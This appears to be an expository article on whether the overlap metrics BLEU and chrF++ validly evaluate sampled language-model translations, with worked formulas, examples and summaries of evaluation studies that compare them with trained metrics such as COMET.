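# Whether BLEU and chrF++ are valid for evaluating varied, non-deterministic model outputs

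## How the metrics work and why sampled outputs raise the question

BLEU and chrF++ are automatic scores for machine-written text, mainly machine translation. Both measure how much wording an output shares with a *reference*, a human translation of the same source. Kishore Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU in 2002. Maja Popović proposed chrF in 2015 and extended it to chrF++ in 2017. The scores take very little computation, and researchers have long used them to decide which of two translation systems is better.

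That practice developed around systems that gave one fixed output per source. Large language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same request can produce a different text each time. Several of those texts may be equally good yet share very different amounts of wording with the one reference. Researchers disagree about whether counting shared wording measures quality under these conditions, and much of the disagreement depends on how models pick words and what the metrics count.

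### One source, many outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the text so far. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so the same source normally yields the same output. *Sampling* draws the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In the notation of *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022), each token is a draw

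$$y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}_{<t})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the source and $\mathbf{y}_{<t}$ the tokens already drawn. The drawing stops when the model draws a marker that ends the text. Because every later probability depends on the earlier draws, one different word near the start can send the rest of the sentence down another path. Outputs that a system produces for the same source in this way are its *candidates*.

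*Temperature* controls how adventurous the draws are. It rescales the probabilities before the draw:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives "postponed" a probability of 0.6, "delayed" 0.3 and "moved" 0.1 after "The talks were". A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, "postponed" rises to 0.78 and "moved" drops to 0.02. At 1.5, "postponed" is at 0.52 and "moved" at 0.16. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

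*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that decoding methods that maximize probability produce bland or repetitive prose in open-ended writing, which gives developers a reason to sample. But plain sampling occasionally picks a bad token, because the thousands of very improbable tokens together hold enough probability. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Top-k sampling, a simpler alternative, draws from a fixed number of the most probable tokens. The finding about bland prose does not show that greedy decoding translates badly, because translation allows much less freedom than open-ended writing.

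Greedy decoding is also no longer available everywhere. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature, nucleus or top-k setting a user sends. It describes the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone evaluating these models has to use the provider's sampling settings.

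Even where greedy decoding is available, it produces only one of the many outputs a model could give. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a school arithmetic problem that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved under greedy decoding but got wrong in 89% of 128 sampled attempts at a temperature of 1. A score for the greedy answer alone would have been a poor guide to what users of the sampled model receive. A computer can mark each of these samples right or wrong because the problem has one right answer. Translations can't be marked this way because a text has an enormous number of acceptable translations.

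Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to count the possible translations of a sentence. Their annotators took 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, about 24 words long on average, and built up English equivalents phrase by phrase. In the paper's example, the Spanish phrase "el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi", an annotator lists wordings for the office (premier, head of government and so on), ways of adding the nationality, and ways of attaching the name. Five wordings for the office, two constructions for the nationality, two forms of the name and three arrangements make sixty versions. After Dreyer and Marcu merged the work of all the annotators, the median was about 21 billion English versions per Arabic sentence and 26 billion per Chinese sentence.

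Some of these versions are clumsy. Dreyer and Marcu showed three English speakers the 1,836 versions closest to actual human and machine translations, and at least one of the three accepted 90% of them as grammatical. The unchecked versions may well be worse. But discarding nine in ten would still leave about two billion, and an evaluation with one reference compares every candidate with only one of them.

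### BLEU

Take as the reference "The talks were postponed until Monday because of the storm", and two candidates for the same source:

- Output A: "The talks were postponed until Sunday because of the storm."
- Output B: "Because of bad weather the meeting was put off to Monday."

Output A gets the day wrong, while output B gets it right in different words. A strict reviewer might object that B's "bad weather" is vaguer than "storm", but B would not mislead readers about the day.

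BLEU rests on n-gram precision. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words, and the precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU clips the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it appears in the reference. "The" appears there twice, so an output made of the word "the" ten times over would have a precision of 2/10 for single words, where an unclipped count would give it full marks. With $g$ running over the distinct n-grams of the output,

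$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{output}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{output}}(g)}$$

Standard BLEU uses n-grams of one to four words. If case and punctuation are ignored, nine of the ten words in Output A match. The exception, "Sunday", appears in two of the nine word pairs, three of the eight triples and four of the seven four-word sequences, so the precisions are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7.

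Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a system could print only the words it was sure of. BLEU therefore multiplies by a *brevity penalty*, which depends on the output length $c$ and the reference length $r$:

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \geq r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

The full score is the penalty times the geometric mean of the four precisions, usually multiplied by 100:

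$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Output A is as long as the reference, so its brevity penalty is 1. The product of its precisions is 0.1875, whose fourth root is 0.658, so it scores about 65.8. The fragment "The talks were postponed" has perfect precision at every n-gram length, but it has only four words to the reference's ten, so its penalty is $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.223, and it scores 22.3.

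Four of Output B's eleven words ("because", "of", "the" and "Monday") match the reference, as does one of its ten word pairs ("because of"). No sequence of three or four words matches. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, so a zero in any of them makes the score 0. The translation with the wrong day scores more than 65, and the four-word fragment scores 22.

Output B scores zero partly because BLEU is being used on one sentence. For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the matches and the totals over all texts before dividing, so at least one run of four nearly always matches. For single sentences, evaluators often *smooth* the counts, for instance by adding one to the matches and to the total for every n above 1. This raises Output B to 16.5 and Output A to 70.0, so the order stays the same. This invented example shows only that such a reversal can happen, and experiments are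 needed to measure how often it happens in real output.

### chrF and chrF++

BLEU matches whole words, so it treats "postpone" and "postponed" as entirely different. The chrF score matches character n-grams, from single characters to sequences of six, so two forms of the same word earn partial credit. This helps most in languages such as Russian, where word endings change often.

chrF also measures *recall*, the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the output, where BLEU has only its brevity penalty to deal with omissions. Let $P$ be the precision averaged over the six lengths and $R$ the recall averaged in the same way. The score combines them into an F-score:

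$$F_\beta = (1 + \beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how much more recall counts than precision, and the standard value is 2. An output with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 scores 0.44, while one with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.67. Leaving out material that is in the reference therefore lowers the score more than adding material that is not.

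Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, tested $\beta$ values of 1, 2 and 3 against human ratings of single translated sentences. Values of 2 and 3 performed almost equally well, and both beat 1. Popović chose 2, partly because other researchers had found that tuning a system with a value of 3 led to overlong sentences.

The same paper introduced chrF++, which adds two word-level measurements, for single words and word pairs, to the six character-level ones. It takes a plain average of the eight precisions and another of the eight recalls, then combines them with the same F-score formula as before. Popović added the word measurements because a score from word n-grams up to length four often rated good translations too low, while the character score perhaps rated some poor ones too high. Including short word n-grams gave scores between the two. Averaged over translation into English from six languages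 and from English into Russian, the correlation with human ratings was 0.526 for the four-word score, 0.574 for chrF and 0.585 for chrF++ (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The gain from chrF to chrF++ is small, and Popović said that the data were not enough to show whether word pairs were worth including alongside single words.

The table gives the running example under all three scores, with spaces left out of the character n-grams.

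| | Output A (wrong day) | Output B (reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 9/10 | 4/11 |
| Word pairs matched | 7/9 | 1/10 |
| Runs of three words matched | 5/8 | 0/9 |
| Runs of four words matched | 3/7 | 0/8 |
| BLEU, unsmoothed | 65.8 | 0 |
| chrF | 90.2 | 34.0 |
| chrF++ | 88.6 | 31.8 |

Counting character matches raises Output B's score above zero, largely because "because of" and "Monday" are long matching strings. Output A's score also rises, but by less. "Sunday" and "Monday" share four of their six letters, so character matching barely penalizes the mistake that matters most to a reader. The gap between the two outputs is still about 57 points.

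COMET, the best-known *trained metric*, is a neural network fitted to human ratings of translation quality. It uses the source text, the output and usually a reference to predict the rating a human would give, so it does not depend on counting shared words.

### Valid for what purpose

BLEU and chrF++ measure overlap correctly, but the dispute is about what that overlap is evidence of. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, compares using BLEU to testing an AIDS drug by its effect on the amount of virus in the blood, when medical researchers care about whether patients live longer or better. The substitute is acceptable only if other studies have shown that it tracks the real outcome. Similarly, a score is *valid* to the extent that it can stand in for human judgement of quality, and researchers have to check this by collecting both and measuring how closely they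 correlate.

Reiter borrows a scale from a German institute that assesses medical treatments. It counts a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and 0 to 0.70 as low. The institute takes a substitute measure seriously only if its correlation is at least medium. By that standard, chrF++'s correlation of 0.585 on single sentences is low, although it was the highest average in Popović's comparison.

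Whether these metrics are valid depends on what the score is used for, and two uses matter most. At the *system level*, an evaluator averages or pools over a test set to judge which system translates better. At the *segment level*, the evaluator judges whether a particular sentence or passage is good, or better than another. Reiter found that BLEU mostly reached medium or high correlations for comparing whole translation systems but did poorly on individual texts.

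A metric that scores single sentences unreliably can still rank systems correctly if its errors are random, because scores that are too high and too low can cancel out when averaged over two thousand sentences. Errors that all go in the same direction do not cancel. Suppose one system often rephrases, as Output B does, and another stays close to the wording that human translators favour. The system that rephrases will consistently lose points, however good its translations are, and a larger test set will make the wrong result look more certain.

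Sampling complicates both uses. It adds chance variation to every score, which more texts or more samples can average out. It may also change a system's typical wording, an effect that averaging does not remove. Sampling also creates a need to compare several candidates from the same system, which rarely arose when each source had one fixed output. This segment-level task is hard because the candidates may differ in little except wording.

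### A study of sampled translation

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask in *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* whether the scores that researchers use for fixed outputs can also evaluate systems that sample. They tested 22 systems. Four were dedicated translation models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The other 18 were general language models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniCPM families, the largest of which was DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters.

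The test material came from the 2023 and 2024 editions of WMT, an annual conference that runs translation competitions. It covers six directions, from English into Chinese, German and Russian and back, with 11,947 source texts when each direction is counted separately. Wang and colleagues ran all 22 systems only on the English–Chinese pair and tried five models on German and Russian to see whether the pattern carried over.

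For each source, every system produced ten candidates at a temperature of 0.5, without top-k or nucleus sampling. Each system's greedy output served as its baseline. In separate experiments with five models, Wang and colleagues varied the temperature and raised the number of candidates to 20 and then 50.

They scored the outputs with BLEU, chrF++ and other overlap metrics, with trained metrics including COMET, and with several measures of *embedding similarity*, which measure how close two texts lie in a model's vector space. For each source, they took the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the ten scores, plus the score of one randomly chosen candidate, and averaged each of these *group-level measures* over the test set. A developer can compare the resulting system rankings with the greedy ranking to see whether a leaderboard built on single outputs still holds for a system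 that samples.

Two features of this design affect how widely its results apply. Finding a minimum or maximum requires scoring every candidate separately, and Reiter found BLEU weakest when it was used to score individual texts. Averaging over sources afterwards reduces some of the random error, but only after the metric's scores have determined which candidate counts as "worst". The main language pair also includes Chinese, which is written without spaces between words, making it difficult to use any score that counts words. Popović entered only plain chrF for Chinese in the 2017 WMT metrics competition because it is unclear what a Chinese word is.

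The study also has no human ratings. Wang and colleagues considered it impractical to have people rate so many candidates from so many systems, and they didn't use language models as judges because these tend to favor text by other language models. Their data can therefore be used to check whether a metric ranks the systems the same way under greedy decoding and under sampling. A metric could produce identical rankings and still give the Sunday translation a higher score every time.

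## The case against overlap metrics

Critics of BLEU and chrF++ argue that a metric should not be used to judge quality if it prefers a translation that wrongly says "Sunday" to a correct one that says "put off". Overlap metrics penalize good wording that is missing from the reference, and they barely penalize a small change that ruins the meaning. These faults need different remedies, because a second reference might contain "put off" but would not increase the penalty for "Sunday".

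### Harmless rewording and harmful small changes

Output B changes almost every word, so it is hard to see how much any single change lowers the score. The table shows the effect of three changes to the reference, made one word at a time, and repeats Output B for comparison.

| Change to the reference | Effect on the meaning | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "postponed" becomes "delayed" | almost none | 65.8 | 81.0 |
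| "Monday" becomes "Sunday" (Output A) | wrong day | 65.8 | 88.6 |
| "not" added before "postponed" | reversed | 70.2 | 93.1 |
| whole sentence reworded (Output B) | slight | 0 | 31.8 |

The synonym "delayed" and the error "Sunday" get the same BLEU score because each replaces one word in the middle of the sentence and breaks the same number of matches. BLEU counts every word that is missing from the reference as equally wrong. Adding "not" lowers the score less, because all ten words of the reference remain. chrF++ does worse than BLEU here. It scores the harmless synonym below both mistakes, since "delayed" shares little more than its ending with "postponed", while "Sunday" keeps most of "Monday".

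These cases are constructed. A very bad translation usually differs from the reference in many places and scores badly under any metric, so overlap can work tolerably well for systems that make many mistakes. The critics' argument gets stronger as systems improve, because a good system makes few errors, some of them only a word or a number long, and much of the remaining difference from the reference may be legitimate rewording.

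### What sampling adds

Suppose readers are equally happy with the three verbs the earlier model chose between, "postponed", "delayed" and "moved", and the rest of the sentence matches the reference. Greedy decoding always picks "postponed" and scores 100 BLEU. At a temperature of 1, the model picks another verb in 40% of its outputs, each of which scores 65.8, so the average drops to 86.3. At 1.5, the average is 83.5, more than 16 points below greedy decoding, even though readers are just as happy with the outputs.

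The drop could be larger in real output, because a different verb also changes the probabilities of everything that follows it. Higher temperatures also produce more mistakes. A falling score can therefore reflect both lower quality and different wording, and the two effects cannot be separated using the score alone.

The example also shows a problem with using scores to compare candidates. Some candidates score 100 and others 65.8, but a developer who kept the highest-scoring one would only be selecting the verb that the reference translator happened to use.

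Human translators vary as well. Marie (2022), in *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task*, looked at source segments that occur more than once in a test set. In the English–Japanese set, the human references had 63 differing translations among 122 repeated segments, the highest count in any of the 21 translation directions. Marie points out that context can force a different Japanese translation of the same text. In ten directions, the human translators translated every repeated segment the same way each time. The Japanese figure is an extreme, but it undercuts the idea of the reference as a fixed target.

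Differences that few readers would notice can change BLEU scores. Marie standardized the punctuation marks and character encoding in each system's output and scored it again. The German–French output of one online translation service gained 4.9 BLEU points and overtook a rival whose score had not changed. The rival still scored about ten points higher on COMET.

### Scrambled sentences and wrong rankings

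The best-known attack on BLEU is much older than language models that sample. In 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, worked out how many scrambled versions of a translation would keep its score. They cut the translation wherever two neighbouring words do not form a pair found in a reference. Every matched run of three or four words lies inside one of the resulting pieces, because all the word pairs within it match too. The pieces can therefore go in any order without losing a match. A translation with $k$ words and $b$ matched word pairs falls into $k - b$ pieces, which gives

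$$(k - b)!$$

possible orders.

One example is a machine translation of a sentence about a prisoner whom guards led to a plane bound for Miami. The translation has 18 words and punctuation marks, and 10 of its adjacent pairs match a reference translation. Keeping those pairs together leaves 8 pieces, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders. One order begins "which will he was, when taken". Some sentences from the system with the second-best BLEU score in a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the American standards agency, have more than $10^{73}$ such orders.

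Under the formula, rewording the reference increases the number of word orders that would score at least as well, even when the rewording is good. Output A has ten words and seven matched pairs, which leaves 3! = 6 such orders. Output B has eleven words and one matched pair, which leaves more than 3.6 million. Callison-Burch and colleagues noted that the count shrinks as a translation approaches a reference.

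Replacing words that match no reference with other unmatched words also leaves the BLEU score unchanged. In the Miami sentence, "when" and "taken" appear in none of the four references, so a system could output "black" and "helicopters" instead and get the same score. BLEU also gives all words equal weight, so dropping a name lowers the score no more than dropping an article.

Callison-Burch and colleagues called this a theoretical point, and it has since lost some force because current language models rarely produce scrambled sentences. The count does show that two outputs with the same BLEU score can differ enormously in quality, but not whether this changes the ranking of real systems. Callison-Burch and colleagues offered two cases to address that question.

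In the Arabic–English part of the NIST evaluation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth under BLEU. A sentence about an Iranian minister's boycott of a conference illustrates why. The system ranked second under BLEU garbled the sentence and never mentioned the boycott, and two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for conveying the meaning. The judges' favourite entry translated it clearly and got 5 and 4. Yet the garbled version matched 27 single words in the reference translation and the clear one 24, and both matched the same number of three-word sequences. The clear version lost matches because it used "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" where it had "meddling".

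English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced that winning entry by picking among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. The other six entries were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and most of their developers had tuned them to raise BLEU. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in the judges' ratings of meaning. With the edited entry included, the figure fell to 14%. Seven data points are very few, but the pattern suggests that BLEU tracks judges' ratings when systems resemble each other but not when one of them words things differently.

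In the other case, which involved no human editing, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a translation program built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems on French–English parliamentary debates. They weakened one of the statistical systems by training it on 1/64 of the data, so that its BLEU score was only slightly above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system and found Systran far better than its BLEU score implied. The statistical systems had learned from the same body of debates that supplied the references, so they had probably picked up its phrasing, an advantage that Systran lacked.

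A similar split has appeared among current systems. *TACTIC* (2025), which presents a translation method using cooperating language-model agents, reports that BLEU and chrF often favour Google Translate and DeepL, while trained metrics favour leading language models such as OpenAI's o1, Claude and Gemini. This disagreement is between metrics, so human ratings are needed to settle which are right.

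Callison-Burch and colleagues still accepted BLEU for tracking changes to one system, for comparing systems that work in similar ways, and for tuning a system's settings until a better metric was proposed. They rejected it for comparing systems built on very different principles.

### The record across many studies

Individual failures do not show how common failure is, so Reiter's review gathered every study that met fixed criteria. Reiter searched the titles in a computational linguistics archive in June 2017 and kept the papers that correlated BLEU with human evaluations of at least five systems or five texts. This left 34 papers with 284 correlations.

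Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU only for diagnostic evaluation of translation systems, where developers want a quick way to discard bad ideas. The evidence did not support using BLEU to evaluate individual texts or systems for tasks other than translation, or as a paper's main evidence that a new method works.

Reiter's main worry was how much BLEU's correlation with human judgement varied, even though most of the system-level correlations for translation were medium or high. The ten WMT competitions from 2007 to 2016 all compared BLEU with human rankings of news translation between English and German. For German into English, the correlation ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013. For English into German, it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Part of the drop in 2014 may come from a switch to a different correlation formula that year, but that change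 cannot explain the earlier swings. A researcher with a new set of systems therefore cannot know in advance whether BLEU will agree with human judgement.

Reiter also noted that only one of the papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the texts, and all of those correlations were low or negative. He added that it was unknown whether BLEU was fair to neural networks, which were then replacing statistical systems.

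### Replies that share no words

The penalty for rewording is extreme in conversation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active. A model's reply that accepts and mentions a new film about Turing is perfectly sensible, but its BLEU score is 0.

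Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5, then discarded the ratings of two who agreed poorly with the others. Each volunteer rated five replies to each of 40 conversations, 20 from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. On Twitter, the usual four-word version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.34 with the ratings. On Ubuntu the correlation was 0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance. The volunteers were not just guessing, because when Liu and colleagues split them randomly into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

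Even the Twitter figure overstates how well BLEU works. Only four of the replies scored meaningfully above zero, and the correlation came from the tiny credit that smoothing gives for shorter matches. A version limited to single words and word pairs reached a correlation of 0.36, but this fell to 0.20 after Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the". That version also gave replies at least six words longer or shorter than the reference little more than half the score of the rest, though the volunteers rated the two groups almost equally.

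Metrics that compared word meanings through embeddings did no better, with correlations of about 0.21 to 0.23 on Twitter and no reliable correlation on Ubuntu, so the problem is not limited to exact word matching. A good reply can mean something quite different from the reference, which Liu and colleagues say makes dialogue harder to evaluate than translation, where the output has to keep the meaning of the source. Their correlations therefore do not carry over directly to translation, but they indicate how overlap metrics perform when the range of acceptable outputs is very wide.

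*RECOM* (2026) found a related weakness when overlap metrics scored answers to open-ended Reddit questions, even with a median of 14 human replies per question for comparison. BLEU and ROUGE, an overlap metric from text summarization, reliably scored real answers above answers paired with the wrong question, but they barely separated one model from another, and model rankings changed with the variant of the metric.

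### "Stop using BLEU"

Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) gave *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* the subtitle "Stop Using BLEU". The paper reports on a yearly contest for metrics, which WMT runs alongside its contest for translation systems. They tested metrics on translations from English into German, English into Russian and Chinese into English, with texts from news, social media, online shopping and customer conversations.

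The human ratings were more careful than in most earlier studies. Professional translators or trained raters, who could see the surrounding document, marked each error in a translation and judged how serious it was. The penalty was usually 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. Raters could therefore penalize a wrong day heavily as a major error without penalizing a harmless synonym.

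Competition entries tend to resemble each other, so Freitag and colleagues also added translations to make the outputs more varied. For some of these, they drew 256 samples per source and applied *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which selects the candidate most similar to the rest according to a metric. This makes the test closer to sampled output than the older studies were, but each system still contributed only one translation per source.

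They ranked every metric on 201 tasks covering different languages, text types and ways of measuring agreement with the raters, then took a weighted average of the ranks. The table compares the top two metrics, both trained, with chrF and BLEU. The middle column gives the share of system pairs that the metric ranked in the same order as the raters. Guessing would get half right. The last column gives a rank correlation with the raters for single segments.

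| Metric | Average rank | System pairs correct | English–Russian segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX XXL | 1.20 | 85.0% | 0.420 |
| COMET-22 | 1.32 | 83.9% | 0.400 |
| chrF | 4.70 | 73.4% | 0.168 |
| BLEU | 5.31 | 70.8% | 0.140 |

BLEU came 19th of the 20 metrics in the official ranking, and chrF came 16th. No metric that used a reference did worse than BLEU. The trained metrics led in all four types of text, which answered a common worry that they would work only on news articles, which made up most of their training data.

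For English into German, Freitag and colleagues had two human translations, so they could use one as the reference and treat the other as a system's output. Raters ranked this second translation above all but one of the machine systems. Including it in the comparison lowered BLEU's correlation with the human ratings of systems from 0.18 to 0.04 and chrF's from 0.35 to 0.16, but COMET-22's only from 0.77 to 0.76. This would be expected if overlap metrics undervalue good translations worded differently from the reference. However, Chinese into English had no comparable drop, so the effect depends on the translations involved.

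The evidence on small but serious errors is more mixed. Four research teams paired correct translations with flawed ones containing errors such as a changed number, name or negation. Trained metrics did better than overlap metrics on these sets overall. But several of the metrics still handled wrong names and numbers poorly, so replacing chrF++ does not guarantee an appropriate score for "Sunday".

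Defenders of overlap metrics can fairly say that the result also depends on who rates the translations. For translation into English, WMT had asked crowd workers to compare outputs with a reference, without seeing the source. Against those ratings the order reversed, with chrF picking 66.6% of winners correctly and COMET-22 62.6%. Freitag and colleagues suspected that the workers had quickly compared surface wording, which is close to what chrF does. Quality checks had also rejected 63% of the workers' ratings. In 13 other translation directions, mostly professional raters compared outputs with the source, and COMET-22 led again, by 84.2% to 76.2%. The second group's judgements deserve more weight.

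The 2022 ranking is no longer settled. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues found that chrF agreed with human raters on single segments better than COMET-22 did.

### Whether the faults average out

Defenders have a general reply to most of these examples. Nobody should use BLEU to choose between two sentences, they say, and over a whole test set the unlucky scores cancel the lucky ones. But averaging removes only random error. For a metric that averages sentence scores, the gap between systems X and Y over $n$ sentences is roughly

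$$\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y = (\bar{q}_X - \bar{q}_Y) + (d_X - d_Y) + \text{noise}$$

where $\bar{q}$ is a system's true average quality and $d$ is what it typically gains or loses through its choice of wording. The noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If chance moves a single sentence's score by about 20 points, it moves the average over 2,000 sentences by less than half a point. The wording term, $d_X - d_Y$, does not shrink.

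The reply therefore holds when both systems depart from the reference's wording to about the same degree. The six similar NIST entries did, and their BLEU scores agreed well with the judges' scores. The reply fails in cases like Systran's, and in a comparison of one model at two temperatures if the higher setting produces wording further from the reference. The WMT22 systems fall between these cases, with BLEU picking the wrong system in about three pairs out of ten.

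Statistical significance tests do not solve this problem, because they estimate only the noise in the scores. Marie found that every BLEU gap above 0.9 points passed such a test. Yet in 11 of the 21 translation directions, the system that COMET ranked first was not among the best under BLEU or chrF. A significant BLEU gap rules out luck, but it does not show whether the higher-scoring system translates better or only matches the reference's wording more closely.

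## The case for keeping overlap metrics for limited uses

Defenders of BLEU and chrF++ mostly accept these faults, but argue that they do little harm in certain uses and that some of those uses have no better tool. For example, a developer might change one setting in a translation system and need to check quickly whether anything broke. The old and new versions word things in much the same way, so wording hardly affects the comparison. Even critics such as Callison-Burch and Reiter allowed this kind of use.

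### Cheap, repeatable and open to inspection

Overlap scores take very little time to compute. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) timed a standard BLEU program at 0.0008 seconds per text, against 0.039 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter neural network that rates answers. A team that scores 50 candidates for each of 2,000 sources has 100,000 texts to score after every change. At those speeds, this takes 80 seconds with BLEU and over an hour with the network.

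The scores are also repeatable. The same output and reference always give the same number, provided evaluators split the text into words in the same way. A language model used as a judge may score the same output differently each time, and its provider may withdraw the model. However, a system that samples may still produce different output each time it runs.

Researchers' habit of reporting BLEU is also a reason to keep it. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, found BLEU scores in 341 of the 345 translation papers they examined from two leading conferences. *Nsanku* (2026), a study of translation for Ghanaian languages, acknowledges BLEU's faults but still reports BLEU and chrF to allow comparison with earlier work. Such comparisons are sound only when both studies used the same test set and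 references.

Finally, anyone can trace an overlap score back to the text. For Output A, a developer can list the lost matches and see that they all contain "Sunday". COMET returns a score without a list of matches to inspect.

### Which errors each kind of metric misses

A more ambitious defence of overlap metrics is that they catch serious errors that trained metrics miss. When an output changes a name or number that appears in the reference, it always loses matches. A trained metric's score may barely change, because the rest of the sentence still means the same thing. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) started from this contrast in *BLEU Meets COMET* and tried to combine the strengths of both kinds of metric.

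DEMETR is the first of two collections of deliberately flawed translations used to test the metrics. It has 31,000 examples translated into English from ten languages. Each example pairs a Google Translate output with a copy that has exactly one added mistake, and a metric passes if it scores the original higher. COMET passed 93.7% of the time, chrF 87.2% and BLEU 78.5%. On the errors classed as critical, COMET passed 95.8% of the time, chrF 90.8% and BLEU 79.3%. So overlap metrics are not better than COMET at catching serious errors in general.

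The second collection, ACES, covers 146 language pairs and a wider range of problems. The two kinds of metric fail on different problems in it. The table restates the results of Glushkova and colleagues as the percentage of translation pairs in which the better translation scored higher, where guessing would give 50%.

| Error in the worse translation | BLEU | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content added | 87 | 82 | 67 |
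| Content left out | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Text left untranslated | 89 | 96 | 85 |
| Wrong language | 83 | 85 | 54 |
| Mistranslation | 35 | 51 | 59 |
| More specific than the source | 8 | 15 | 64 |
| Vaguer than the source | 7 | 20 | 54 |
| Error that takes world knowledge to spot | 5 | 35 | 60 |

COMET does little better than guessing when a translation is in the wrong language, an error that any count of words shared with the reference easily detects. In the lower rows, BLEU picks the right translation well under 50% of the time, because the wrong one usually shares more wording with the reference.

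These results do not list names and numbers separately, so they only partly test the original claim. A wrong name or number lowers an overlap score, but a harmless synonym such as "delayed" can lower it just as much. A lower score can therefore flag an error only when the rest of the text stays fixed, which rarely happens with sampled candidates.

Glushkova and colleagues tried three ways of adding overlap information to COMET. The simplest was a weighted average of COMET, chrF and BLEU, with the weights tuned to agree with human ratings. COMET received 93% of the weight, and the average did no better than COMET alone on the WMT22 ratings, with a mean rank correlation of 0.317 against 0.321. Another method, feeding the BLEU and chrF scores into COMET's network as extra inputs, raised COMET's correlation only to 0.323.

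The third method worked best. It aligned each output with the reference, marked each word piece as matching or not, and trained COMET with those marks. The correlation with human ratings rose to 0.334, a small but statistically significant gain. On DEMETR, where 1 means that the metric ranks every pair correctly and 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.875 to 0.924. On ACES it rose only from 0.196 to 0.198, while a version of COMET trained on examples with planted errors reached 0.263. Shared wording evidently carries some information that COMET lacks. This supports running an overlap metric beside a trained one, or building the information into the trained one, but it only weakly supports relying on overlap alone.

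### Averaging sentence by sentence

Some of the blame for BLEU's poor record may lie with the usual practice of pooling the counts over the whole test set before dividing. If $m_i$ is the number of matches in sentence $i$ and $w_i$ the number of n-grams in the output, a simplified pooled score is

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \sum_i \left(\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\right)\frac{m_i}{w_i}$$

The right-hand side shows that pooling gives each sentence a weight in proportion to its length. Scoring the $n$ sentences separately and averaging gives them all the same weight:

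$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{m_i}{w_i}$$

If a test set has one 40-word sentence with 10 matching words and four 10-word sentences with 8 matching words each, pooling gives 42 matches out of 80, or 52.5%, while averaging the five separate scores gives 69%. Neither is wrong in itself, because pooling weights all words equally and averaging weights all sentences equally.

Cavalin and colleagues compared the two methods, along with a third called bootstrapping, on 492 sets of system outputs from the 2023 WMT metrics data. For bootstrapping, they drew 1,000 random sets of 1,000 sentences from each system's output, allowing repeats, gave each set a pooled score, and averaged the 1,000 results. They then correlated the scores from all three methods with human ratings of whole systems. Some raters marked individual errors, covering three language pairs, and others gave each translation an overall score,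 covering eight language pairs.

| | Error marking | Overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, pooled | 0.425 | −0.006 |
| BLEU, bootstrapped | 0.762 | 0.456 |
| BLEU, averaged by sentence | 0.776 | 0.729 |
| chrF, pooled | 0.392 | 0.285 |
| chrF, bootstrapped | 0.804 | 0.793 |
| chrF, averaged by sentence | 0.806 | 0.802 |
| COMET | 0.923 | 0.926 |

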